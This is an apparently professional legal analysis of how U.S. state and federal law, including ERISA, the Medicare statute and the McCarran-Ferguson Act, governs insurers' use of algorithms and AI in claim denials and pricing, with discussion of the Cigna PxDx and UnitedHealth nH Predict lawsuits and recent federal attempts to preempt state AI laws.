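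Public figures on denials are incomplete and measure different things. Insurers denied about a quarter of health insurance claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025). On HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, insurers denied 19% of claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2023. Many of those denials involved paperwork or services the plan didn't cover, and only about 6% were based on medical necessity. State laws on AI in medical-necessity decisions therefore affect a small share of all denied claims, though probably many of the most serious ones.

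Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, fully or partly denied 6.4% of about 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023, according to federal data. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

That last figure suggests that many denials are wrong, but it doesn't show how many, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Successful appeals amount to about 10% of all denials (0.117 × 0.817), and nobody knows how many of the 88% that were never appealed would have been overturned.

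None of these figures isolates the effect of algorithms. The best-known attempt is a 2024 report by a U.S. Senate subcommittee, which found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of post-acute care, according to the insurance broker NFP. Post-acute care is treatment after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for it rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests that automation contributed to the increase, but many plans had relaxed prior authorization early in the pandemic, so 2020 may have been an unusually lenient year.

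In the NAIC's health survey, far more insurers reported using AI to approve requests than to deny them. But software that approves 85% of requests also determines which 15% go to a physician, who may be inclined to defer to the software.

### Employer plans and ERISA

State laws on utilization review do not reach most people with employer coverage. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on pensions and other benefits from private employers, overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Congress wrote it this way so that a company with workers in many states could run one benefit plan under one set of rules.

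The savings clause of ERISA, the federal law governing employee benefits, preserves state insurance laws, so an insurer that sells health coverage to an employer must still obey them. To qualify, a state law must be directed at insurers and substantially affect how insurers and customers share risk. Limits on automated denials probably qualify, since the Supreme Court in 2002 upheld an Illinois law that gave patients an independent medical review when their insurer refused care.

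The deemer clause then exempts many employers from those laws. Large companies often self-fund their health plans, meaning they pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process claims. The clause bars states from "deeming" such a plan to be an insurer in order to regulate it, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1990 that self-funded plans are therefore exempt from state insurance law.

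California's Senate Bill 1120 requires a licensed professional to decide the case when an insurer's software recommends refusing care such as an MRI scan. The law protects workers whose employer bought a policy, but not those whose employer funds its own plan, even if the same insurance company issues their cards and its software recommends the same refusal. The cards need not show which kind of plan a worker has.

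KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) found that 71% of workers with employer coverage were in self-funded plans. The share was 25% at firms with fewer than 200 workers and 85% at larger firms. The survey includes state and local governments, whose plans ERISA does not cover, so the share beyond the reach of state law is somewhat lower than 71%. At small firms it may be higher than 25%, because 38% of covered workers there have "level-funded" plans, which combine a small self-funded part with insurance against large claims.

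The newer state laws either work around this limit or accept it. Colorado's law covers pharmacy benefit managers and review companies, but only when they work for an insurer. Illinois's law on downcoding excludes self-funded ERISA plans.

The U.S. Department of Labor oversees self-funded plans. Its claims rules set deadlines and require an explanation of each denial. If a denial was based on medical judgment, the plan must consult a suitable health professional when the patient appeals. The rules do not require this for the original decision, so software could make it alone, and patients who did not appeal would then never have a clinician look at their case.

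ERISA also limits what a patient can win. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the law displaces state lawsuits for damages over a plan's refusal to cover care, even when an insurer made the decision. A patient can generally sue only for the benefit or for a court order, so an insurer that wrongly refuses a $1,500 scan usually risks paying $1,500 and perhaps some legal fees.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna has been sued over PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." The system compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that procedure. If a doctor orders a vitamin D test and the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the system marks the claim for denial and a Cigna physician signs off. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's physicians had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

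Patients sued Cigna in California that July. They describe mass denials "without meaningful medical review" in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm."

Whether a tool counts as AI could matter under some state laws. California's law covers any software tool, so it would clearly include a list of matching codes. Colorado's applies to an "artificial intelligence system," a term it takes from the state's general AI law, and might not cover a fixed list. Laws that cover only AI could miss one of the simplest and fastest ways to deny claims.

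On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. All six plaintiffs lost their claim for unpaid benefits under ERISA. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, and two others also lost their remaining claims. The judge accepted Cigna's sworn statement that their bills never went through PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The other three plaintiffs kept two claims, one for a court order or similar relief under ERISA and one under California's unfair competition law.

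The dismissal of those three plaintiffs points to a practical obstacle for patients, who usually cannot tell from a denial letter whether software played a part in the decision. Some will therefore sue over a system that was never used on their claim. Alabama has required insurers to disclose their use of AI since October 2026, and Utah will do so from January 2027. These disclosures may help if they are specific enough.

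The court has not ruled on whether PxDx is lawful. In August 2026 the two sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the federal government pays to cover people on Medicare. The preemption clause in the Medicare statute is broader than ERISA's. Federal standards for these plans supersede any state law about them, except for laws on licensing and solvency, so a state can't apply its own rules on medical necessity or algorithms to them.

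The clause also blocks some private suits. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a California case that accused UnitedHealthcare, under state law, of misleading older people about its Medicare plans (Hilton 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

Medicare plans follow rules set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, instead of state rules. Since 2024, plans have had to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances and have a physician or other suitable professional review each denial before issuing it. CMS lets plans use AI to assist if the tool accounts for the patient's condition and the treating doctor's recommendation, according to Holland & Knight (2026). CMS has also told plans that they cannot end coverage of nursing-home care based on a predicted length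 of stay alone.

This comes close to California's rule, so people in Medicare Advantage have stronger formal protection than workers in self-funded plans. That protection depends on enforcement by CMS, however, and the agency declined to adopt further AI safeguards in its rule for 2026.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The warning about predicted stays matches the main accusation against nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient leaving the hospital with past patients of similar age, diagnosis and physical function, and predicts how long they will need care. For example, it might predict 17 days in a nursing home for a patient with a broken hip whose doctor expects 35. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used such predictions to cut off payment and pressed its staff to follow them. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not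 make coverage decisions.

Patients and the families of deceased patients, including Gene Lokken's, sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal denials, but that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of the denials appealed. If those figures are right, they are a strong reason to investigate, though the few appealed denials are weak evidence about the accuracy of the rest.

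In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that the Medicare statute preempted several of the state-law claims. The breach-of-contract claims survived only where they concern the terms of the plan, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The plan's documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions. A court can therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, and it need not apply a state's standards for medical care to do so.

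Because *Lokken* is about who really made the decisions, the court allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence on how the tool works (Chipman and Graham 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents, including internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The *Huskey* plaintiffs have had much less success getting documents, partly because they could not name the tool they were suing over.

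UnitedHealth then raised a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The doctrine could limit the case if the plaintiffs seek a partial refund of their premiums. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year before (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On September 1, the magistrate judge allowed the change and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The court had yet to decide whether the case could proceed as a class action.

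### Which regulator governs a denial

The same software can fall under different regulators depending on who pays the claim. The table shows who generally regulates each kind of coverage.

| Coverage | Main regulator | Rule on algorithmic denials | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or home policy | State insurance department | Unfair claims settlement statute, with no special rule for algorithms in most states | Complain to the department; sue on the policy |
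| Individual health policy | State insurance department or, for many California plans, the Department of Managed Health Care | State law on AI in utilization review, where one exists | Appeal; ask for independent review; sue under state law |
| Employer plan that buys insurance | The state for the insurer; the U.S. Department of Labor for the plan | The same state law, plus federal claims rules | Appeal; ask for independent review; sue under ERISA |
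| Self-funded plan of a private employer | U.S. Department of Labor | Federal claims rules, which do not mention algorithms | Appeal; ask for independent review; sue under ERISA |
| Self-funded plan for public employees | The state, with some federal oversight | State law if the legislature includes these plans, as Washington's does | Appeal; other remedies vary by state |
| Medicare Advantage | CMS | Decision based on the individual patient; a clinician reviews denials | Use Medicare's appeals process; possibly sue for breach of the plan's terms |
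| Medicaid managed care | State Medicaid agency and CMS | Federal Medicaid rules, plus state AI law where it applies | Appeal to the plan, then ask for a state hearing |

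## The McCarran-Ferguson Act

ERISA and the Medicare statute displace state insurance rules because Congress wrote them with health coverage in mind. Most federal statutes do not mention insurance, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 can protect state insurance law from them. Lawyers call this reverse preemption because a federal statute ordinarily prevails over a conflicting state law.

### From *Paul v. Virginia* to the 1945 Act

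Virginia once required out-of-state insurers to deposit bonds with the state before their agents could get a license. Samuel Paul, an agent for New York fire insurance companies, paid a $50 fine for selling a policy without a license. He appealed, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress control over interstate commerce. In 1869 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that issuing an insurance policy is not commerce, and for the next 75 years the states regulated insurance almost alone.

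The Court reversed its position in 1944. Federal prosecutors had charged the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, a group of nearly 200 fire insurers, with fixing prices and boycotting competitors. The Court held that an insurer doing business across state lines takes part in interstate commerce, so the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, applied to it. By the same logic, any federal statute written in general terms might override state insurance law, even if Congress had not considered insurance when passing it.

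Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in March 1945 and based much of it on a bill from the NAIC. The Act opens by declaring that state regulation of insurance is in the public interest and that Congress's silence does not bar it. This declaration matters because courts can normally strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that the Act had removed this limit for state insurance regulation, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told state legislators in *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026). An insurer therefore can't defeat Colorado's regulation by arguing that it disrupts a pricing model used in forty states.

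### The test

The protection against federal statutes is in section 1012(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. "No Act of Congress shall be construed to invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance." The exception is for a federal act that "specifically relates to the business of insurance." Courts turn this into four questions:

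1. Is the federal measure an act of Congress?
2. Does it specifically relate to the business of insurance?
3. Did the state enact its law to regulate the business of insurance?
4. Would the federal measure invalidate, impair or supersede the state law?

The state law prevails only if the answers are yes, no, yes and yes. The NAIC (2025) applied the test to a general federal ban on state AI rules and concluded that insurance rules would survive, but only after a period of uncertainty in the courts.

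### Is it an act of Congress?

A federal agency's regulation gets its authority from a statute, so courts apply the test to that statute. Courts treat the president's agreements with other countries differently. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), such agreements preempted a state insurance law.

Many European insurers never paid out on life policies that Jewish families had bought before the Second World War. In July 2000 President Clinton signed an agreement under which Germany created a foundation worth 10 billion marks, half of it from German companies, to compensate victims. In return, the U.S. government agreed to tell American courts that it favored dismissing suits against those companies, and to urge the states to leave the matter to the foundation. An international commission, which included the NAIC, handled the insurance claims.

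California instead tried to pressure insurers with a 1999 law that required every insurer in the state to disclose all policies that it or any related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose its license. Federal officials warned that the law could wreck the negotiations, but the state's insurance commissioner promised to enforce it anyway, and insurers sued.

The Supreme Court struck down California's law, 5 to 4. California had argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act authorized the law, but the Court held that the Act limits what Congress can displace through its power over commerce. The Act does not protect states against the president's conduct of foreign affairs.

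The holding in *Garamendi* is fairly narrow. Presidents had long settled claims left over from wars, and the agreements carried out a consistent foreign policy. California's interest was weak because its law covered only policies sold in Europe at least 55 years earlier. A president who ordered states to stop regulating insurers' algorithms would have none of these advantages, and Sullivan & Cromwell's slides note that preemption has to start with Congress. An agreement with another country about AI would be closer to the facts of *Garamendi*. Even then, a state has a much stronger interest in what its drivers pay for insurance than California had in prewar European policies.

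The McCarran-Ferguson Act limits how acts of Congress affect state insurance law, but it does not protect that law from equal protection challenges. In 1985 the Supreme Court used the Equal Protection Clause to reject an Alabama tax that charged out-of-state insurers more than local ones. Sullivan & Cromwell warns that states that require insurers to prevent racially disparate results could also face equal protection suits.

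### Does it specifically relate to insurance?

A 1916 federal statute allowed national banks to sell insurance in towns of up to 5,000 people. Florida banned most banks from selling insurance in 1974. Barnett Bank, a national bank with a branch in a small Florida town, bought an insurance agency there in 1993, and the state's insurance commissioner ordered the agency to stop selling most of its products.

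The lower courts sided with Florida because they thought the federal statute was about banking. A unanimous Supreme Court reversed them in *Barnett Bank of Marion County, N. A. v. Nelson* (1996). Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that a statute can specifically relate to two things, just as a ban on dogs in city parks relates to dogs and parks. The federal statute explicitly mentioned insurance, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects states mainly against "inadvertent federal intrusion."

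Florida also argued that Congress had to state explicitly that it was displacing state law. The Court disagreed, finding it enough that the statute dealt expressly with insurance and conflicted with Florida's ban.

Congress can therefore override state rules on insurers' algorithms without passing an insurance law. A statute about "automated decisions" in general would probably leave those rules in place. A statute that listed decisions about "credit, employment and insurance" might override them, because Breyer gave a similar list as an example of a specific reference. A single word may not always be enough, though, since he also emphasized detailed references that alert insurers and regulators while a bill is pending. The Medicare statute easily meets the standard for private Medicare plans, so the McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect state rules on those plans from preemption.

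### Does the state law regulate the business of insurance?

After an Ohio court declared American Druggists' Insurance Company insolvent in 1986, the federal government claimed more than $10.7 million on bonds the company had issued. A federal statute gives the government first priority when someone who owes it money becomes insolvent, but Ohio law ranked government claims fifth, behind administrative costs, some wages, policyholders and general creditors.

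In *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold part of Ohio's order for paying an insolvent insurer's creditors. The Court reasoned that a law putting policyholders first regulates the business of insurance because insurers exist to pay policyholders. Priority for the costs of liquidation also qualified, because no one could be paid without a liquidation. Priority for employees and general creditors did not qualify. The table shows the effect on an insurer with $20 million left. Its figures are hypothetical except for the government's claim, and it omits wages.

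| Claim | Federal order | Ohio's order | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative costs, $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Policyholders, $15 million | $8.3 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Federal government, $10.7 million | $10.7 million | $0 | $4 million |
| General creditors, $5 million | $0 | $4 million | $0 |

The Act can thus protect only part of a statute, and this could happen with a state AI law. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of external data plainly regulates insurance. The case for protecting a general AI law that covers employers, landlords and insurers is much weaker, even where the law applies to an insurer's underwriting.

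The phrase "business of insurance" has a narrower meaning in antitrust cases. The Act exempts that business from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, and courts read antitrust exemptions strictly. In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), a health insurer had asked a committee of ten chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments were necessary and their fees reasonable. A chiropractor whose bills the committee had criticized sued, claiming the arrangement was a price-fixing conspiracy.

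The Court considered whether the practice transfers or spreads risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and whether only the insurance industry takes part in it. The committee met none of these criteria, because the customer's risk had passed to the insurer when the policy began, the customer cared only whether the claim was paid, and the committee's members were not in the insurance business. The three dissenters objected that deciding claims is central to insurance. The majority did not deny this, but answered that the committee only gave advice, which the insurer could ignore.

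A vendor's software that recommends denying care somewhat resembles the peer review committee in *Pireno*. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, in JD Supra's *Trump’s AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, uses the case to argue that state rules may be open to federal challenge where they apply to insurers' marketing, fraud detection or hiring software.

That argument probably goes too far for fraud detection and claims. The Court explained in *Fabe* that the protection for state laws is broader than the antitrust exemption, because it covers any law whose aim is to control the business of insurance. It also counted the performance of an insurance contract as part of that business. A state that limits how insurers use software to deny claims is regulating whether they perform their contracts, even if another company wrote the software. Rules on hiring software are much harder to defend this way.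 The NAIC's plan to register vendors falls somewhere in between, since it would apply to companies outside the industry in order to control insurance prices.

ERISA's savings clause uses language similar to the Act's, but in 2003 the Supreme Court stopped relying on McCarran-Ferguson cases to interpret the clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reconciling McCarran-Ferguson (Insurance) Case Law and ERISA Preemption*.

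The state measure must also be a law. In 2002 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected an attempt to rely on an attorney general's opinion and an insurance department's administrative policy. That ruling weakens the case for protecting the NAIC model bulletin, which is a department's explanation of existing statutes. A state defending its AI oversight would have a stronger case if it relied on the statutes themselves or on a formal regulation such as Colorado's.

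### Would the federal law impair the state law?

Humana's health insurance in Nevada was supposed to pay 80% of hospital charges and patients the other 20%. Patients alleged that a Humana hospital secretly gave the insurer large discounts. On a $5,000 bill, the insurer might pay $550 while the patient still paid $1,000, which was 65% of what the hospital received. Nevada's insurance commissioner settled with the insurer for a $50,000 fine. The patients sued under the federal racketeering statute, RICO, which allows triple damages.

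Nevada also prohibited this kind of fraud, so the dispute was about whether a different federal penalty would "impair" state law. Humana wanted the word to mean that Congress had withdrawn from insurance unless it expressly said otherwise. The patients wanted it to cover little more than a direct conflict. In *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both readings and held that a federal law impairs a state insurance law if it does any of these things:

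- directly conflicts with state regulation;
- frustrates a policy that the state has declared;
- interferes with the state's administrative regime.

In Humana Inc. v. Forsyth (1999), the Supreme Court held that applying RICO to insurers did not invalidate, impair, or supersede Nevada's insurance law. Nevada already let policyholders sue insurers, and its punitive damages for fraud could exceed the damages available under RICO. The Court also noted that Nevada had filed no brief objecting to RICO's use in the case.

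Insurers often lose on this question because federal law forbids conduct that the state also forbids. The case would have been different if Nevada had a statute allowing insurers to keep such discounts secret.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, but a proviso in section 1012(b) restricts its power over insurers. The FTC Act and the antitrust laws apply to insurance only to the extent that it "is not regulated by State Law." Most other federal statutes give way to state insurance law only if they would impair it, but under the proviso it is enough that the state regulates the practice. The Court drew this contrast in *Humana*, noting that Congress could have given every federal statute the same limit and did not.

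In 1958 the Supreme Court applied the proviso to FTC orders that told two insurers to stop deceptive advertising. Most states had their own statutes against deceptive insurance advertising, and the Court held that these barred the FTC from regulating that advertising in those states. It did not examine how actively each state enforced its statute. Two years later the Court limited the rule in a case about a Nebraska insurer that mailed advertisements to people in other states. Nebraska's law did not block the FTC, because the regulation has to come from the state where the advertising affects customers.

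Almost every state now has an unfair trade practices act for insurance, so the FTC can do little about an insurer whose pricing algorithm is unfair. Since 1980, it has not even been able to study the insurance business unless Congress asks it to. The FTC wrote its 2007 report on credit-based auto insurance scores because Congress ordered it to.

The FTC can still act against companies that supply insurers. In January 2025 it accused General Motors of collecting drivers' location and driving data without proper consent and selling the data to firms that passed it on to insurers. Collecting data from a car's computer is not the business of insurance, even if an insurer later uses the data to set a price.

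### Lawsuits over insurance scores

The most direct test of how the Act applies to an algorithm was a lawsuit over credit scoring. Six nonwhite customers sued Allstate, alleging that it used a credit-scoring system to steer people like them into more expensive policies. They relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which bars intentional discrimination in contracts and property, and on the Fair Housing Act. Allstate argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act left insurance pricing to the states.

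In *DeHoyos v. Allstate Corporation* (2003), the Fifth Circuit let a civil rights suit over Allstate's scoring proceed. Everyone agreed that the civil rights statutes do not specifically relate to insurance, but Allstate had named no Texas or Florida law that required or condoned its scoring. Allstate argued that a judge would become a "super actuary," overruling fifty insurance departments. The majority replied that judges often decide whether a business practice breaks civil rights law without running the business.

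One judge dissented in part from the Fifth Circuit's decision in *DeHoyos v. Allstate Corp*, accepting that the claims of intentional discrimination could continue but not the claim of disparate impact. Insurers' business depends on separating higher risks from lower ones, so a rule against unequal results conflicts with the pricing method itself. This is the insurers' strongest argument, but it does not answer the majority, because the Act protects state laws rather than insurance pricing as such.

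In April 2004 the Supreme Court declined to stop the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Allows Discrimination Suit Over Allstate’s Use of Credit Scoring* (2004), and Allstate later settled. Texas and Florida had passed statutes on credit scoring in 2003, while the appeal was pending. The new laws did not apply to Allstate's earlier conduct, but they would apply to later cases.

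Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner in Texas, sued Farmers under the Fair Housing Act. He claimed that undisclosed factors in its credit scores raised premiums for minority customers, but he did not allege intentional discrimination. SCOTXblog's *Ninth Circuit certifies a question about Texas insurance law to the Texas* recounts that a trial judge dismissed the case after concluding that the 2003 Texas statute was meant to approve credit scoring even if it had a disparate impact. A panel of the Ninth Circuit (2009), the appeals court for California and other western states, reversed because it did not read Texas law that way.

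Eleven judges of the same court then reheard the case. The Ninth Circuit's *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2010) held that the Fair Housing Act covers the pricing of home insurance, but that a state insurance law can displace it. The federal suit would impair state law if Texas permitted scores with a racially disparate impact, but would support it if Texas banned them. The judges asked the Texas Supreme Court, which answered in 2011 that Texas insurers may use race-neutral credit factors even if they produce a racially disparate impact, and this ended Ojo's case.

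The two suits challenged the same practice in the same state, and the main difference was a statute. Rosenbluth (2017) describes the McCarran-Ferguson Act as an unexpected obstacle for the civil rights groups that brought such cases.

Courts also disagree about how specific a state's law must be to block a federal suit. In 2008 the Eighth Circuit, which covers Missouri, dismissed a suit alleging that insurers charged homeowners more in largely Black neighborhoods. It reasoned that a federal judge would have to redo the state's supervision of rates. The Fifth Circuit had rejected much the same argument in *DeHoyos*. Under the Eighth Circuit's approach, an insurer may need only a functioning system of state rate review to block such a suit, and nearly every state has one.

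Suits over claims handling are more likely to survive a McCarran-Ferguson defense. Judge Kendall declined to dismiss *Huskey v. State Farm* on McCarran-Ferguson grounds in 2023, and a state statute is unlikely to permit an insurer to investigate Black customers' claims more often than White customers' claims. A statute that expressly allowed automated fraud scoring might give insurers an argument, but only if it also addressed the effects of the scoring.

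### The fair-housing rule on disparate impact

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Fair Housing Act, adopted a rule on disparate impact in 2013. The rule's steps are nearly the same as those in New York's 2024 letter on insurers' use of AI, but in court the company has to prove that it has a legitimate reason, and the plaintiff has to identify a less discriminatory alternative.

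Insurers asked HUD for an exemption, and HUD refused. In 2014 a federal judge in Illinois found that HUD had not dealt adequately with the insurers' McCarran-Ferguson objection. HUD answered in 2016 that the effect of the Act depends on each state's law, so courts should decide it case by case. That is consistent with *Ojo*, but it means the outcome could differ in each state where an insurer sells.

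HUD's position on the rule has since changed with each administration. In 2020 HUD replaced it with a version more favorable to defendants, but a court blocked that version before it took effect. HUD restored the 2013 standard in 2023. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove its rule and leave the standard to the courts.

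Private plaintiffs could still sue if the rule were removed, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself permits disparate-impact claims. But they would lose a settled procedure and, for now, a federal agency willing to bring cases.

The view that the Fair Housing Act covers insurance at all is also under threat, though less visibly. The Ninth Circuit adopted that view in *Ojo* by deferring to HUD's reading of an ambiguous text, as the Sixth and Seventh Circuits had done before. The Fourth Circuit had held the opposite in 1984, before HUD adopted its regulation. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference but said that older decisions remain valid. *Ojo* therefore still binds courts in the western states, but judges elsewhere now have to interpret the text for themselves. Insurers have a reasonable argument that insuring a house is not a "service" connected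 with selling it. The counterargument is that few people can buy a house without insurance, because lenders require it.

### Strict and lax state rules

The McCarran-Ferguson Act protects a state's choice whether or not it benefits customers. A state that bans credit scores and a state that permits them can both invoke it against a general federal statute.

| State law on credit scores in home insurance | Federal law | Likely result |
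|---|---|---|
| Bans them | General statute that lets companies use any accurate data | The state ban survives |
| Permits them, even with a disparate impact | Fair Housing Act | The federal suit fails, as in *Ojo* |
| Does not mention them | Fair Housing Act | The suit can proceed, as in *DeHoyos*, though perhaps not in the Eighth Circuit |
| Bans or permits them | Statute that expressly regulates credit scores in insurance | The federal statute prevails |

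Suppose the insurer in the earlier credit-score example sold home insurance. A court applying the Fair Housing Act might push its prices from $530 and $670 toward $550 and $650, which remove the part of the difference that comes from race. In Texas, the insurer could keep the original prices. In a state with a strict ban on proxy discrimination, federal and state law would both support the corrected prices.

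Most courts have refused to treat a state's silence as permission. The Seventh Circuit did so in 1992, in a suit over redlining, the practice of refusing or overcharging customers in minority neighborhoods. "If Wisconsin wants to authorize redlining, it need only say so," the court wrote, as the Fifth Circuit later quoted it. In 2001 the Eleventh Circuit likewise refused to conclude that Alabama had approved all other kinds of discrimination in life insurance by banning one.

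This requirement gives voters some protection, since few legislators would want to vote openly for redlining. It protects them less when the permission is technical, because a statute that lets insurers use any "actuarially justified" model attracts little attention. An insurer could still cite that statute as a declared policy that prices may follow cost regardless of their racial effect. The rating laws already define unfair discrimination by expected losses and expenses, so some insurers will argue that every state has adopted this policy.

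Commissioners who rely on the McCarran-Ferguson Act to defend Colorado's rules also strengthen Texas's right to allow what Colorado forbids. Consumer advocates who want a national rule against biased algorithms cannot count on a general civil rights statute to reach insurers in permissive states. They would need Congress to pass a law that names insurance, and Congress could just as easily use such a law to override stricter state rules.

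## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Since spring 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several ways to stop states from regulating AI. These efforts have mostly targeted AI laws in general rather than insurance, so their effect on insurance departments depends largely on the McCarran-Ferguson Act. None has displaced a state insurance rule so far.

### The ten-year moratorium

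In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause also covered "automated decision systems," which included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence a human decision. A generalized linear model that gives a 19-year-old driver a multiplier of 1.6 would probably meet this definition. In a December 2025 letter to congressional leaders, the NAIC warned that such definitions would cover the spreadsheets, simulations and scripts that insurers use every day.

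The House exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI and comparable systems alike. The ban on excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates applies to every price, however the insurer calculates it, so the exemption might have protected it. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' external data (Senate Bill 21-169) singles out data and models, so the state would probably have needed the 1945 Act to defend it.

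Colorado would have had a good case that the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 protected its law from the moratorium. The moratorium would have been a general act of Congress that did not mention insurance, and it would have prevented the state from enforcing a statute written for insurers. But someone would have had to raise the 1945 Act in court. An insurer facing a penalty could have cited the moratorium as a defense, and federal appeals courts, which already interpret the 1945 Act differently, could have disagreed for years about whether it protected the state's law.

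Senate budget procedure excludes provisions that have no real effect on spending or revenue. The moratorium's Senate sponsors therefore made it a condition of federal broadband money, so a state that took the money would have had to pause its AI laws. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

### The defense bill

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to block enforcement of state AI laws. House leaders wanted to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Congress passed the bill that December without the language.

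The leaders never agreed on a public text. A general ban would have left insurance laws in place, as the House moratorium probably would have, but a ban that specifically named insurance decisions might not have.

On December 4, the NAIC asked Congress to reject any moratorium or at least to explicitly exclude state regulation of insurers' AI from it. An explicit exclusion would protect the states better than the 1945 Act does, because insurance departments could rely on it without first winning a lawsuit.

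### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself cancel a state law. Sullivan & Cromwell told state legislators in July 2026 that this one "does not (and cannot) preempt state law." Trump gave the agencies several tasks:

- The attorney general was to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
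- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
- Commerce was to deny certain broadband money to states with such laws, and other agencies were to look for similar conditions they could put on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its statute overrides state AI laws.
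- White House advisers were to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules.

*Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on AI Executive Order* (2025) asked the administration to reconsider, or at least to affirm that states regulate AI in insurance.

The Commerce Department's list of state AI laws was due in March 2026. The department had not published it by July 16, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, and it is unclear whether it has since. The list could matter to insurance departments because a state with a law on it could lose money or face a lawsuit. Trump's order named only one state law as an example, Colorado's general AI law.

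The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The proposal rests on a theory Trump set out in the order, that a state deceives consumers if it makes companies alter truthful AI outputs.

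In the earlier credit-score example, the FTC could argue that the original prices of $530 and $670 are the truthful output because they match the average cost of each class, and that correcting them for race to $550 and $650 alters that output. But a price is an offer, not a statement of fact. In addition, the FTC Act applies to insurance only where a state does not regulate it, and every state regulates unfair discrimination in insurance. The FTC's theory is probably the weakest of the federal efforts against an insurance department.

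An FCC standard would also have little effect on insurance departments. The communications statutes behind it are not about insurance, so the 1945 Act would protect state insurance laws from them. Sullivan & Cromwell sees minimal risk to insurance regulation from either agency.

### The litigation task force

The Justice Department's task force is running and has three main legal arguments, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. It can argue that a federal statute preempts a state law, that the state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, or that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause. The 1945 Act largely protects state insurance laws from the preemption and commerce arguments, but not from an equal protection claim.

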